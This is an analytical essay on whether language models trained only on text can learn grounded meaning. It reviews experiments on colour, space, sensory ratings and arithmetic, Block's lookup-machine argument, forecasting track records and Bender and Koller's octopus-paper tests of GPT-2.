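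The failures of small networks don't establish a limit on large ones. The orbit network's trouble with gravity came at least partly from how it received coordinates, and the worst taxi networks were trained only on efficient routes. Researchers have also found maps of cities and dates inside language models. Each finding covers one domain, so evidence that a model represents where cities are doesn't show whether it represents how cold the cheese in a fridge is.

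## What text teaches about colour, space and the senses

Colour is a good domain for measuring how much text conveys about perception, because psychologists have already mapped how similar colours look to people. It is easy to confuse knowing how colours relate, for instance that orange looks more like red than like blue, with recognising orange on sight. A text-only model can't attempt to recognise colours on sight because it can't take in light or pixels, so nearly all the evidence concerns whether models know how colours relate.

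### Colour words and colour space

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared BERT and two similar text-only models with CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look. Each colour has three coordinates, for lightness, red versus green, and blue versus yellow. To locate colour words in this space, the researchers used a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. The position of "purple", for example, was the average position of the samples people called purple.

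The researchers then put 18 common colour words into sentences and recorded the models' vectors for those words. They calculated how similar each pair of words was in the model and in CIELAB, and checked whether the two measures ranked the pairs in a similar order. A score of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. BERT's best layer scored 0.26, and when the researchers shuffled the colours, the correlation was no longer significant. Larger versions of BERT did better than smaller ones. The models had therefore picked up only some of the structure of colour from text.

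A second test gave a much higher score. A linear map from the models' vectors to CIELAB explained about 75 percentage points more of the variation than a map trained on shuffled colours. This probably overstates how much the models had learned about colour, because the vector for each colour sample was a blend of the vectors for the words people had used to name it. Samples that looked alike to people therefore got similar blends whatever the model had learned. Simple counts of which words occur near each colour word scored almost as well, at 70 to 72 points.

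Colour words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", matched CIELAB less well. Words that appeared more often in statements like "The banana is yellow" did not match it any better, although such statements are the most obvious way to learn colours from text. In preliminary tests, two models also trained on images or video did about as well as the text-only ones.

### New colours from a few examples

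In Julian Michael's version of the octopus story, the octopus could use "lavender" correctly after six demonstrations on land. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tried something similar with GPT-2 and GPT-3. Their prompt listed 63 colour names with their RGB codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue light. Six were primary and secondary colours, and the other 57 came from one region, such as shades of red. The model was then given the code for a colour from another region, such as navy blue, and had to name it.

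They also tested compass directions, using grids of zeros in which the position of a single 1 showed the direction. They might include examples of north, east and northeast in the prompt, then test the model on south or west.

GPT-3 might have memorised colour codes, which are common on the web. To control for this, the researchers rotated the colour space so that every name got a new code but the relations between colours stayed the same. A lost walker who is pointed east and told it is north will conclude that west is south. A model that relies on relations should adapt to the rotated space in the same way. In a third version, the researchers assigned the codes at random, which destroyed the relations.

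| GPT-3's accuracy | Original | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, first answer | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| Colours, any of three answers | 34% | 36% | 13% |
| Compass directions, first answer | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Compass directions, any of three answers | 60% | 61% | 9% |

The rotated results are good evidence against memorisation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reasonably concludes that GPT-3 had learned the structure of colour space and used it to work out where new colours belong. The GPT-2 models did little or no better on directions than guessing among the eight at random.

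GPT-3's accuracy was still low, even though the scoring counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". That leniency may explain why GPT-3 got 11% of the random codes right. But the scoring gave no credit for near misses, and GPT-3's answers were on average 96 units from the right colour in RGB space, compared with 175 for a colour name picked at random.

GPT-3 received colours as numbers, whereas Michael's octopus saw them. Roughly tracking which numbers are close together may be enough for this task. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that numbers written as text probably can't capture more complex visual input in enough detail.

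### Places and dates

Geography is easier to learn from text because people often write about where places are. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave the names of 39,585 places to Llama 2, a family of text-only base models, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. For the largest model, the probe's R² on places it hadn't been trained on was 0.91. It was 0.86 for places in the United States but only 0.36 for places within New York City, many of them obscure. Similar probes predicted the year a historical figure died (R² of 0.84) and the release dates of songs, films and books (0.89).

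A probe could score well even if the model had no map and recorded only which country each place is in, because the probe itself could learn where the countries are. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out and then tested them on that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guesses would give 50%. Leaving out the country raised this error from 7% to 16%. The probes tended to place the missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, and they admit that a hierarchy of regions could produce the same result.

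They also found single neurons whose activity tracked place or date. When they fixed one date neuron at different values, the model changed the decade it predicted for a famous song, film and book. That shows the model uses this information, at least for dates.

### Judging colours, sounds and tastes

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two colours, sounds or flavours were. The models received written descriptions, such as the code #FF0000 for red, and three examples of human ratings. The highest correlations with people's judgments were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.89 for colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin.

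The pitch and consonant results are the most convincing because the human ratings were new, so they couldn't have been in the models' training data. The modest figure for consonants is also better than it looks, because ratings from two halves of the human group correlated at only 0.46.

For pitch, the models reproduced a well-known effect in which notes an octave apart sound especially alike. A note an octave higher has twice the frequency, and books on music explain this. A model can therefore get the right answer from the frequencies and what people have written about octaves, without anything like hearing a note.

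GPT-4 also reflected a difference between languages by distinguishing light and dark blue when prompted in Russian, which has separate basic words for them. Its colour names still differed from people's in both languages. On an index where 1 means identical groupings of the colour samples, its agreement with people was 0.54 in Russian and 0.59 in English. The English-speaking participants scored 0.73 to 0.75 when compared with people in an earlier laboratory study.

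### Where text falls short

Those experiments covered a few domains that people can describe with numbers or standard terms. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' ratings of about 4,442 ordinary words with human ratings from two large surveys. Seven of the rated features were not directly sensory, such as how pleasant or concrete a word's meaning is. Six concerned the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concerned actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or feet.

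The researchers tested two models trained only on text, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, and two also trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini. For each model and feature, they checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons for the non-sensory features, but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. GPT-4 was the model in all six of those sensory and action comparisons.

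This is the best evidence here for the critics, because the models did worst where theories of grounding predict they should. But it doesn't show that the information is missing from text. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may just write less about the movements involved in using things. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later study in which training models further on some of the human ratings substantially improved their predictions of the rest. If a modest number of examples is enough to produce this improvement, the models may already have had much of the relevant structure, as the experiment with GPT-3 and colours suggests.

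Results also depend on how researchers ask the question. Xu and colleagues' first prompts often produced replies that the models had no body, so the researchers asked instead how much "human beings" experience a thing through each sense. The models were therefore predicting survey answers. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used a more open task, in which 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts, and found that their answers differed greatly and consistently from people's. It also cites studies in which models could approximate people's ratings of emotional and sensory features. A model may therefore be able to predict how people will rate a feature but not list that feature unprompted.

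### What visual training changed

GPT-4 matched people better than GPT-3.5 did, and the gains tended to be largest for features that people associate with vision. The strength of that association explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains and 26% in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that learning from images helps.

Images probably don't explain all of GPT-4's improvement, because it also improved on features that pictures barely convey. For taste, GPT-3.5's agreement with people was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, and GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. For vision, GPT-3.5 was 1.44 below and GPT-4 was 0.47 above. Taste had almost no association with vision in the human ratings, so better training on text is a more plausible cause of the improvement on taste. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which takes only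 text, performed about as well as GPT-4.

Other comparisons support the same conclusion. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the other models was no larger for colour (0.15) than for pitch or taste (0.16 each). In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), GPT-4 matched human ratings better than GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained on sound as well as text and images. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the kinds of data used in training, because commercial models also differ in many other ways. A fair test would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on images.

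### What people blind from birth know about colour

People blind from birth are the closest human comparison to a text-only model when it comes to colour. Studies from 2018 and 2020, which Abdou and colleagues cite, found that such people have a remarkably good understanding of which colours are similar and what colours objects have. These findings refute the old philosophical view that coherent knowledge of colour requires seeing it.

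Xie and Alanwar report that blind people's knowledge of what animals look like agrees with sighted people's on most dimensions, but that blind people learn colour least well. One possible reason is that a person can often work out an animal's size or shape from other facts about it, but touch and reasoning reveal little about whether it is brown or grey.

The comparison helps defenders of language models up to a point. Blind people can't recognise red by sight, but most people wouldn't conclude that the word "red" means nothing to a blind person. Recognition therefore can't be necessary for every kind of competence with a colour word. Harnad replies that blind people build on words they have grounded through their other senses, and this objection still applies because a text-only model has no senses. Xu and colleagues add that touch and vision carry overlapping information, so blind people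 may learn some visual facts by touch.

By the age of 20, a person has also taken in far less language than a large language model is trained on. Xie and Alanwar put the figure at between 30 million and 400 million words, a thousand to a hundred thousand times less than a model's training data. Blind people therefore show that a learner can acquire detailed knowledge of colour without sight, but they don't show that text alone would have been enough for them.

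### Matching words to the world by shape

The philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard has argued that text might determine what words refer to, even without demonstrations. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, the argument relies on higher-order patterns in how words occur together, such as which words appear in similar contexts. Søgaard thinks these patterns are stable across languages and kinds of data. If so, the arrangement of word vectors in a language model should resemble the arrangement of image vectors in a vision model. Someone could then match the two arrangements by their shape, without labels.

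Suppose that in a language model "red" is 1 unit from "orange" and 3 from "blue", while "orange" is 4 from "blue". A vision model has sorted pictures into three unlabelled groups, A, B and C. Group A is 1 unit from B and 3 from C, and B is 4 from C. The only assignment that preserves all the distances is A for red, B for orange and C for blue. In general, the task is to find the matching π that minimises

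Σ [*d*_text(*i*, *j*) − *d*_image(π(*i*), π(*j*))]²

where the sum covers every pair of words *i* and *j*. The number of possible matchings grows very quickly, from 6 for three words to 3,628,800 for ten and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty.

The method fails if the arrangement is too symmetrical. If blue were equally far from red and orange, swapping those two would fit the data just as well. The experiment with rotated colours illustrates this risk, because GPT-3 did equally well when every name had the wrong code. The relations it used didn't determine which code belonged to which name without the examples in the prompt. Søgaard's argument holds only if the full arrangement of concepts is irregular enough to allow a single match.

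It also needs the two arrangements to be similar in the first place. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. The main evidence is that larger vision and language models increasingly agree about which items are close together. But the agreement was still low. In the best-matched pair of models, about 16% of an item's nearest neighbours were the same in both, on average. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether this reflects strong alignment with some noise or a large remaining difference.

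In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Merullo and colleagues offer stronger evidence of similarity. They connected vision models to a language model by training only a single linear map between them, leaving the language model's parameters fixed. The language model then performed competitively on tasks such as describing images. This suggests that the two spaces have a similar structure, since a linear map can do little more than rotate, stretch and shift the vectors. But they trained the map on captioned images, so the experiment doesn't test whether the spaces can be matched by shape alone.

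Dominik Schnaus and colleagues tested that in *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025), using a program to match images with words without any information about which belonged together. They found correct or largely correct matches for many small sets of categories. They also used this method to build a simple image classifier, which did better than chance without any labelled images. These results support Søgaard's idea because they show that shape alone is sometimes enough to link words to pictures.

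This is still far from matching a whole vocabulary. For larger datasets, the researchers selected groups of categories that were especially likely to match. They also knew in advance that each word had a matching set of pictures, whereas a real vocabulary contains words like "justice" and "although" that have none. Both kinds of model also learned from what people chose to photograph or write about, which may make the two arrangements more alike than those of learners with less human guidance.

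Even a perfect match would not let the language model recognise orange by itself, because the vision model does the recognising and the match supplies the name. Søgaard can reply that the link to the world was already implicit in the text, and that adding a vision model only makes it usable. A follower of Harnad would answer that the combined system has some grounding because the vision model learned from images, and that the language model has no more grounding than before.

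## When a claim about meaning becomes a testable prediction

Someone who follows Harnad can say that a text-only model has no grounding even if it ranks colours exactly as people do. This position is consistent, but nobody could use it to predict what the model will get wrong. To make such a prediction, a critic has to add a bridging premise that a system without grounding, or without understanding, can't do some particular task. Critics disagree about whether to accept this premise.

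### From "does not understand" to "will fail"

If a system does the task reliably, either it understands or the bridging premise is false, and the test alone can't settle which.

Searle rejected the bridging premise by stipulating that his answers from the Chinese room were "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers". In a 1999 summary quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the man in the room passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a person from a machine by exchanging typed messages with both. So no test score could refute Searle, but he can't count a computer's mistakes as evidence for his view either, because his argument gives no reason to expect any.

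Bender and Koller linked meaning to behavior when they wrote that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Their claim is riskier than Searle's and more useful, because evidence can count against it.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes the difference precise:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | understands) / P(pass | does not understand)

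For illustration, suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a system understands, and that a system with understanding would pass a certain test 90% of the time. How much a pass should change the 10% estimate depends on how likely a system without understanding is to pass.

| Chance of passing without understanding | Ratio | Chance that the system understands, after a pass |
|---|---|---|
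| 1% | 90 | 91% |
| 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 90% | 1 | 10% |

The top row represents a strong bridging premise, and the bottom row represents Searle's view. Most people are unsure which row is right, so they may reasonably respond to a pass by doubting the bridging premise instead of concluding that the system understands.

A critic also has to specify which task the premise covers. Bender and Koller didn't apply it to small talk, which they thought the octopus could manage, but they did apply it to advice about building a catapult or fending off a bear. This is sensible, but it means a critic has to defend the premise separately for each task.

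### Block's lookup machine

Some defenders of language models reason in the other direction, from good behaviour to understanding. The philosopher Ned Block constructed the classic counterexample in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he attacked the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever.

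Block imagined an enormous but finite list of every conversation that people could type in an hour. A large team goes through it and keeps the conversations in which one side always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. A machine stores these on tape. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds those that begin with A, B and C, and continues in the same way.

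The machine would reply sensibly for the whole hour, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". Credit for a good pun would belong to the programmer who had thought of it. He concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. He didn't require the process to resemble a human one, and would call Martians intelligent even if they processed information quite differently. He admitted he couldn't say much about what the right kind of process was.

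*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. One apparent sign is that the machine couldn't discuss events that happened after the team finished recording. Block replied that an intelligent person could be just as ignorant of the news, as Robinson Crusoe was.

The machine is also far too big to build. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

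(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was refuting a claim about what intelligence *is*.

That answer works against a definition, but it limits what the example shows about real systems. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so it can't be storing 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. If it gives sensible replies to a wide range of new questions, it must be using a more compact method. That method might still be unintelligent. Block suggested that a smaller store of conversations might do as well as an ordinary, easily bored person if it were combined with tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. Good answers are therefore evidence of understanding only as far as they make such alternatives unlikely. Studies of a model's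 internals can help rule some of them out.

### How to score a prediction

Critics rarely wrote their claims as forecasts. To score a claim fairly, a reader needs to know who made it and when, which systems it covered, and what observation would count against it.

The date matters because a 2020 claim that "language models can't do this" could be about the models of that year or about all later ones too. The kind of system matters because the term "language model" has become broader. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sometimes uses "LLM" for any large transformer that processes language, code, images or commands to tools, whereas Bender and Koller's claim was about systems trained only on form. People with different theories of meaning also need to be able to agree on whether the predicted observation has occurred.

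Every claim then gets one of five verdicts. The examples are invented and concern GPT-3's old difficulty, whether cheese melts in a fridge.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | A system of the kind described did what the critic had ruled out | "No text-only model will answer new questions about melting reliably", if one does |
| Held | No such system did it by the stated date or, without a date, by late 2026 | "No text-only model will find the cheese in a photograph" |
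| Held and later overtaken | The claim was true of the systems of its time, but later ones succeeded | "Today's models get this question wrong" |
| Undecided | Results conflict, or the only systems to succeed are ones the claim didn't cover | The first example, if only models trained on images succeed |
| Not a prediction | No result could count against it | "It doesn't know what cheese is" |

A single good result can refute a claim that something will never happen, but without one, the claim has only held so far. The verdict "held and later overtaken" counts against critics only if they presented the weakness as permanent, rather than describing the models of the time. Verdicts should be based on what the critic wrote at the time, even if the critic or an opponent later interprets it differently. Bender denies that "stochastic parrot" is a hypothesis, so the phrase itself is "not a prediction",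 but the empirical claims she and her co-authors made around it should still be judged.

A forecasting contest run by the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt shows why it helps to settle early what counts as a valid result. One question was how well AI systems would do on MATH, a set of competition problems. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best eligible score in June 2023 as 69.6%. The paper that reported this score also described a method that improved performance by about a further 10%, but it didn't count because its developers had trained it on data the rules excluded. GPT-4 later scored 84.3% using a program that ran code, and a reader asked whether that would count on a similar question. Another reader replied that a rule from early 2022 excluded calculators, since a program can try 1,000 possible answers until one works. Few claims about meaning came with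 rules this specific, which is one reason to expect some "undecided" verdicts.

### When success may come from images or feedback

Most current models have learned from more than text, so their failures are more informative about the original claim than their successes. A critic of text-only models can reasonably attribute a success to the extra training, but a failure despite that training makes it less likely that text alone would have been enough.

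For base models trained only on text, by contrast, a success counts directly against the critic, while a failure may mean only that the model didn't treat the prompt as a question. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) gave the base version of GPT-2 the prompt "who was the president in 1880", and the model continued the words as if they came from the middle of a history book. Testers can reduce this problem by putting a few solved questions before the prompt, as GPT-3's users did.

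The article claims that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see in AI comes from training after the next-token stage. Its examples can't establish this, because they compare a small model from 2019 with the commercial products of 2026. One reader objected in the comments that almost all the information in such a system is already in the base model. To settle this, researchers need to compare the same model before and after post-training.

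Yue and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that an automatic check confirmed. They gave both versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* independent attempts is

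1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that succeeds only 2% of the time will almost always fail on a single attempt, but has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100. The reinforcement-learning versions did better with a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base models caught up and then solved more of the problems. This suggests that the extra training mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach.

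The result weakens the objection that post-training must have supplied whatever ability a later model shows, at least for the mathematics, programming and visual problems in the study. Other kinds of post-training may add more. A base model that is right only once in 50 attempts also still supports a critic's prediction that a text-only model would be unreliable.

Recent base models aren't a perfectly clean test either. Web pages now contain a lot of text from chatbots whose training included ratings and pictures, so a new base model may pick up traces of both. Base models from before ChatGPT avoid most of this problem, but they are much weaker.

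### When test questions enter the training data

OpenAI's researchers published the cheese question in 2020, and people have discussed it since, so a later model may have been trained on both the question and its answer. If that model answers correctly, it may only be reproducing a stored answer, as Block's machine does on a larger scale.

A tester can check for this by asking new questions that require the same knowledge. Replacing cheese with butter changes the wording but not the answer, so a model that has memorised "no" would still be right. A better question changes the answer too, such as one about cheese in a fridge that has been unplugged for a day in a hot garage. Entirely new situations are better still, if the tester writes them after the model's training data ends and keeps them private until the test is over.

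Testers can estimate how much of a model's score comes from memorisation by comparing its results on old and new questions. Suppose two models both score 90% on a published test, but on new questions of the same difficulty one scores 88% and the other 55%. Memorisation explains little of the first model's original score and probably much of the second's. The comparison works only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones, which testers can check by giving both sets to people who have seen neither.

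Leaked questions can make a model look better than it is, but they seldom make it look worse. A failure on a famous old question is therefore still good evidence of a weakness, while a success needs to be confirmed with new questions. A strong score on fresh variants shows only that the ability generalises that far, not whether the model learned it from text, images or rewards, so tests on base models are still needed.

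### What researchers and forecasters expected

A critic's failed prediction looks worse if most other people saw the result coming. There is some evidence about what they expected.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. It reported answers from 327 people who had each published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that a generative model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Respondents had estimated the split accurately, guessing that 49% would agree.

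| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| A text-only model could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| A model with images or other data could understand language | 67% | Not reported in the discussion |
| Text-only tests can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |

Only a bare majority rejected the critics' conclusion, so it was a mainstream view. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed that text-only models could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. The sample was about 5% of eligible researchers and overrepresented Americans, so the exact split may be misleading.

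The survey can't show who was right about understanding, because Michael and colleagues deliberately left the word undefined. But judging by responses to the third statement, some researchers thought that a model could learn to understand from text but that no text-only test could measure its understanding. For them, a perfect score on such a test wouldn't settle whether a model understands.

The statement about scaling is closer to a prediction, and doubts about scaling extended far beyond people with views on grounding. In Quanta Magazine's history, Sam Bowman, who co-wrote the survey, recalls that after BERT people generally assumed transformers wouldn't get much better without new breakthroughs. Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student, says that before ChatGPT came out he dismissed the people who believed scaling would lead to general intelligence.

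Numerical forecasts allow a more exact comparison. In August 2021, Steinhardt's group commissioned forecasts on the platform Hypermind of the best scores on four benchmarks. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 and 60 to 70 participants. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the forecasts for June 2022 with the actual scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
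|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Recognising images altered to cause mistakes | 70.4% | 66.6% |

On MATH and MMLU, the two benchmarks that depend most on language, the results fell outside the forecasters' 90% probability range. They had not expected MATH scores to reach about 52% until 2025. A separate group with a strong record, which Steinhardt paid about $2,500, put the chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026 at only about one in four. Steinhardt thinks the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse, but he had only anecdotes as evidence because hardly anyone had written down their predictions.

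The MATH result counts a little less against the forecasters than it seems to. The 50.3% score came from Minerva, which Google announced on 30 June 2022, the date the forecasts were for. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast would have been too high. But MMLU scores also rose faster than expected, and the Hypermind forecasters underestimated them again the following year.

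Forecasters were not always too cautious. A 2023 review on Open Philanthropy's website cites an analysis of 64 AI questions resolved by July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Predictions also improved. Steinhardt found that AI experts did fairly well in 2023, and better than generalist forecasters, once they had to give formal probabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that typical forecasts for 2025 were often close. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were too optimistic about one programming benchmark (a forecast of 88% against a result of 80.9%) and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity one (62% against 82%).

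Nobody asked grounding critics and these forecasters the same questions with fixed dates, so their error rates can't be compared directly. But there is no good evidence that the critics were worse at judging the pace of progress before 2023. People who had money at stake, and who weren't selected for their views on meaning, also badly underestimated that pace. So a critic's mistaken prediction from 2020 or 2021 is weak evidence that ideas about grounding caused the mistake.

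Critics who said a text-only system could *never* do something took a bigger risk than forecasters did. The forecasters who expected 12.7% on MATH in 2022 still expected the score to pass 50% within four years, so they were wrong about the speed of progress but not its direction. A critic made a more serious error if a text-only system has since done what the critic called impossible. Forecasters also adjusted after 2022, so a critic who kept repeating a refuted prediction did worse than they did, even if the original mistake was common.

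## The octopus paper's own tests

Bender and Koller took a bigger risk of being proved wrong than most later critics because they named particular tasks that they said a language model couldn't do. Their claims cover any system trained only to predict strings, which includes GPT-3 and later text-only base models but not today's chatbots. In December 2019, they tested the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which was about half the size of the largest. For the main prompts, they printed the first five completions without picking the best.

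### Three plus five

The octopus paper's second appendix begins with DROP, a reading test whose questions require simple arithmetic on facts from a paragraph. Bender and Koller treated arithmetic as an external world that a system has to connect words to. They prompted GPT-2 with "Three plus five equals" and concluded that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM".

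GPT-2 answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. After "seven" it wrote a conversation between characters called Elsa and Olaf, and after "five" an argument about the Catholic Church. The wrong sums were a real weakness even though GPT-2 was continuing the words as a web page might, because people in stories usually add correctly too.

GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, about six weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper at a conference. Brown and colleagues asked the model questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?", with zero, one, or several solved examples in the prompt.

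| Task | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.2% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 27.4% | 29.2% |

A model could memorise the answers to small sums, so GPT-3's developers searched its training data for the three-digit problems they had tested it on. They found only 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which looking up stored answers would be unlikely to produce.

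The smaller models in the GPT-3 paper are even better evidence against Bender and Koller's explanation. The version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit sums right only about half the time and scored below 10% on all the harder tasks. The full model learned two-digit addition from the same text, so the text contained enough information, and the smaller model most likely failed because of its size. GPT-2 was even smaller and was trained on much less text, so its failure is weak evidence about what can be learned from form.

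A defender could argue that solved examples in a prompt give the model something beyond form. Bender and Koller similarly suggested that declaring what a cue stands for might count as an extra signal, as with "tl;dr", which people had used to make language models write summaries. But GPT-3 solved about three quarters of the two-digit additions without any examples. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, GPT-3 also got the octopus paper's own arithmetic questions right when the blogger Gwern Branwen tried them.

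Even a model with GPT-2's design could learn some arithmetic from text. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes Calculon, a GPT-2 model that the researchers trained further on arithmetic problems with each number split into its digits. Calculon did well on four- and five-digit addition and subtraction, where GPT-3 did badly, but it didn't learn to multiply reliably. Its extra training was all text, although ordinary web pages wouldn't contain so many neatly laid-out problems.

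Later base models didn't need this help. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four of them on simple sums, without any instruction tuning or special training in arithmetic:

| Base model | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 99% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.5% | 99.5% |

The researchers found separate internal pathways for different digit positions, even in models whose vocabularies have a single token for a number like 147. Those models must have learned to treat the number's digits separately. The pathways look like part of a procedure for adding rather than a list of answers.

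It isn't the column addition children learn, though. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) examined how Gemma-2-2b, a smaller model, adds numbers of up to nine digits. The researchers expected a model that added well to have learned general rules, but found that this one hadn't. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that early models were much more accurate with numbers that occur often in text. GPT-3 could add 12345678 and 87654321, for instance, but was generally poor at adding large numbers.

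Part of that weakness came from GPT-3's vocabulary, which split long numbers into irregular chunks. In *GPT 3* (2020), Branwen reports that putting commas in large numbers improved its arithmetic enormously. He concludes that a model's answers can prove that it knows something but can't prove that it doesn't, since another prompt might work. This is too generous if applied without limit, because a tester who tries enough prompts may end up supplying the answer. But it is a fair criticism of using five completions from one model to support a claim about every possible language model.

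The claim about "any pure LM" has proved false. It fails even if "current" limits it to the models of the time, because GPT-3 had already done harder sums when the paper was presented. The claim about GPT-2 was probably true, but it doesn't hold for later models.

Bender and Koller could have avoided this mistake without giving up anything important in their theory. They accept that a learner can memorise replies, and there are only 100 sums of two single digits to memorise. Merrill and colleagues' proof about sums also means that a system could learn arithmetic from form without any link to the world. The failed prediction shows that arithmetic was a bad place to look for the effects of missing grounding, not that GPT-3 understood numbers.

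### Bears and coconuts

In the other appendix, Bender and Koller had GPT-2 take the octopus's place. Their first prompt was a cry for help from someone holding some sticks and being chased by a bear. GPT-2 replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a more elaborate prompt in which a man called Robinson asks a survivalist for help, and the survivalist begins to explain what to do.

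The five completions were no more useful. In one, the advice to Robinson was to punch the bear with a stick, run to the store, and later give the bear all the sticks. In another, it was to go back to civilisation and get his gun. Other suggestions were to strap the sticks to his chest and run, or to hold them over his head until his heart stopped and he felt no fear. The last completion was the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt" followed by what looked like a news report about a bear near a shoreline. When the researchers replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, he told Robinson to hug the bear and die.

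Bender and Koller observed that GPT-2 had learned which actions tend to appear in text near bears and sticks. They thought its advice was useless because it hadn't learned what the words meant. The arithmetic results suggest another explanation, that GPT-2 was too small to make full use of its training data, and an experiment with one model can't show which explanation is right.

In the best-known rerun, from 2020, Branwen gave several of the bear prompts to GPT-3 and, as Michael describes it in *To Dissect an Octopus*, got reasonable-sounding advice "with some cajoling". He used the raw model without further training, which is the kind of system the claim covers. But Branwen wrote the prompts and judged the answers himself, and he was already enthusiastic about GPT-3. Nobody compared its advice with a person's or asked an expert on bears to rate both without knowing which was which.

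Michael thinks the rerun misses the point anyway. He reads the bear as standing for B's ability to deal with new concepts, anticipate what A needs and invent a solution, which has little to do with recalling the National Park Service's advice to hikers. He adds that Branwen almost made Bender and Koller's case, because a model that needs so much coaxing isn't a helpful conversation partner, least of all in an emergency.

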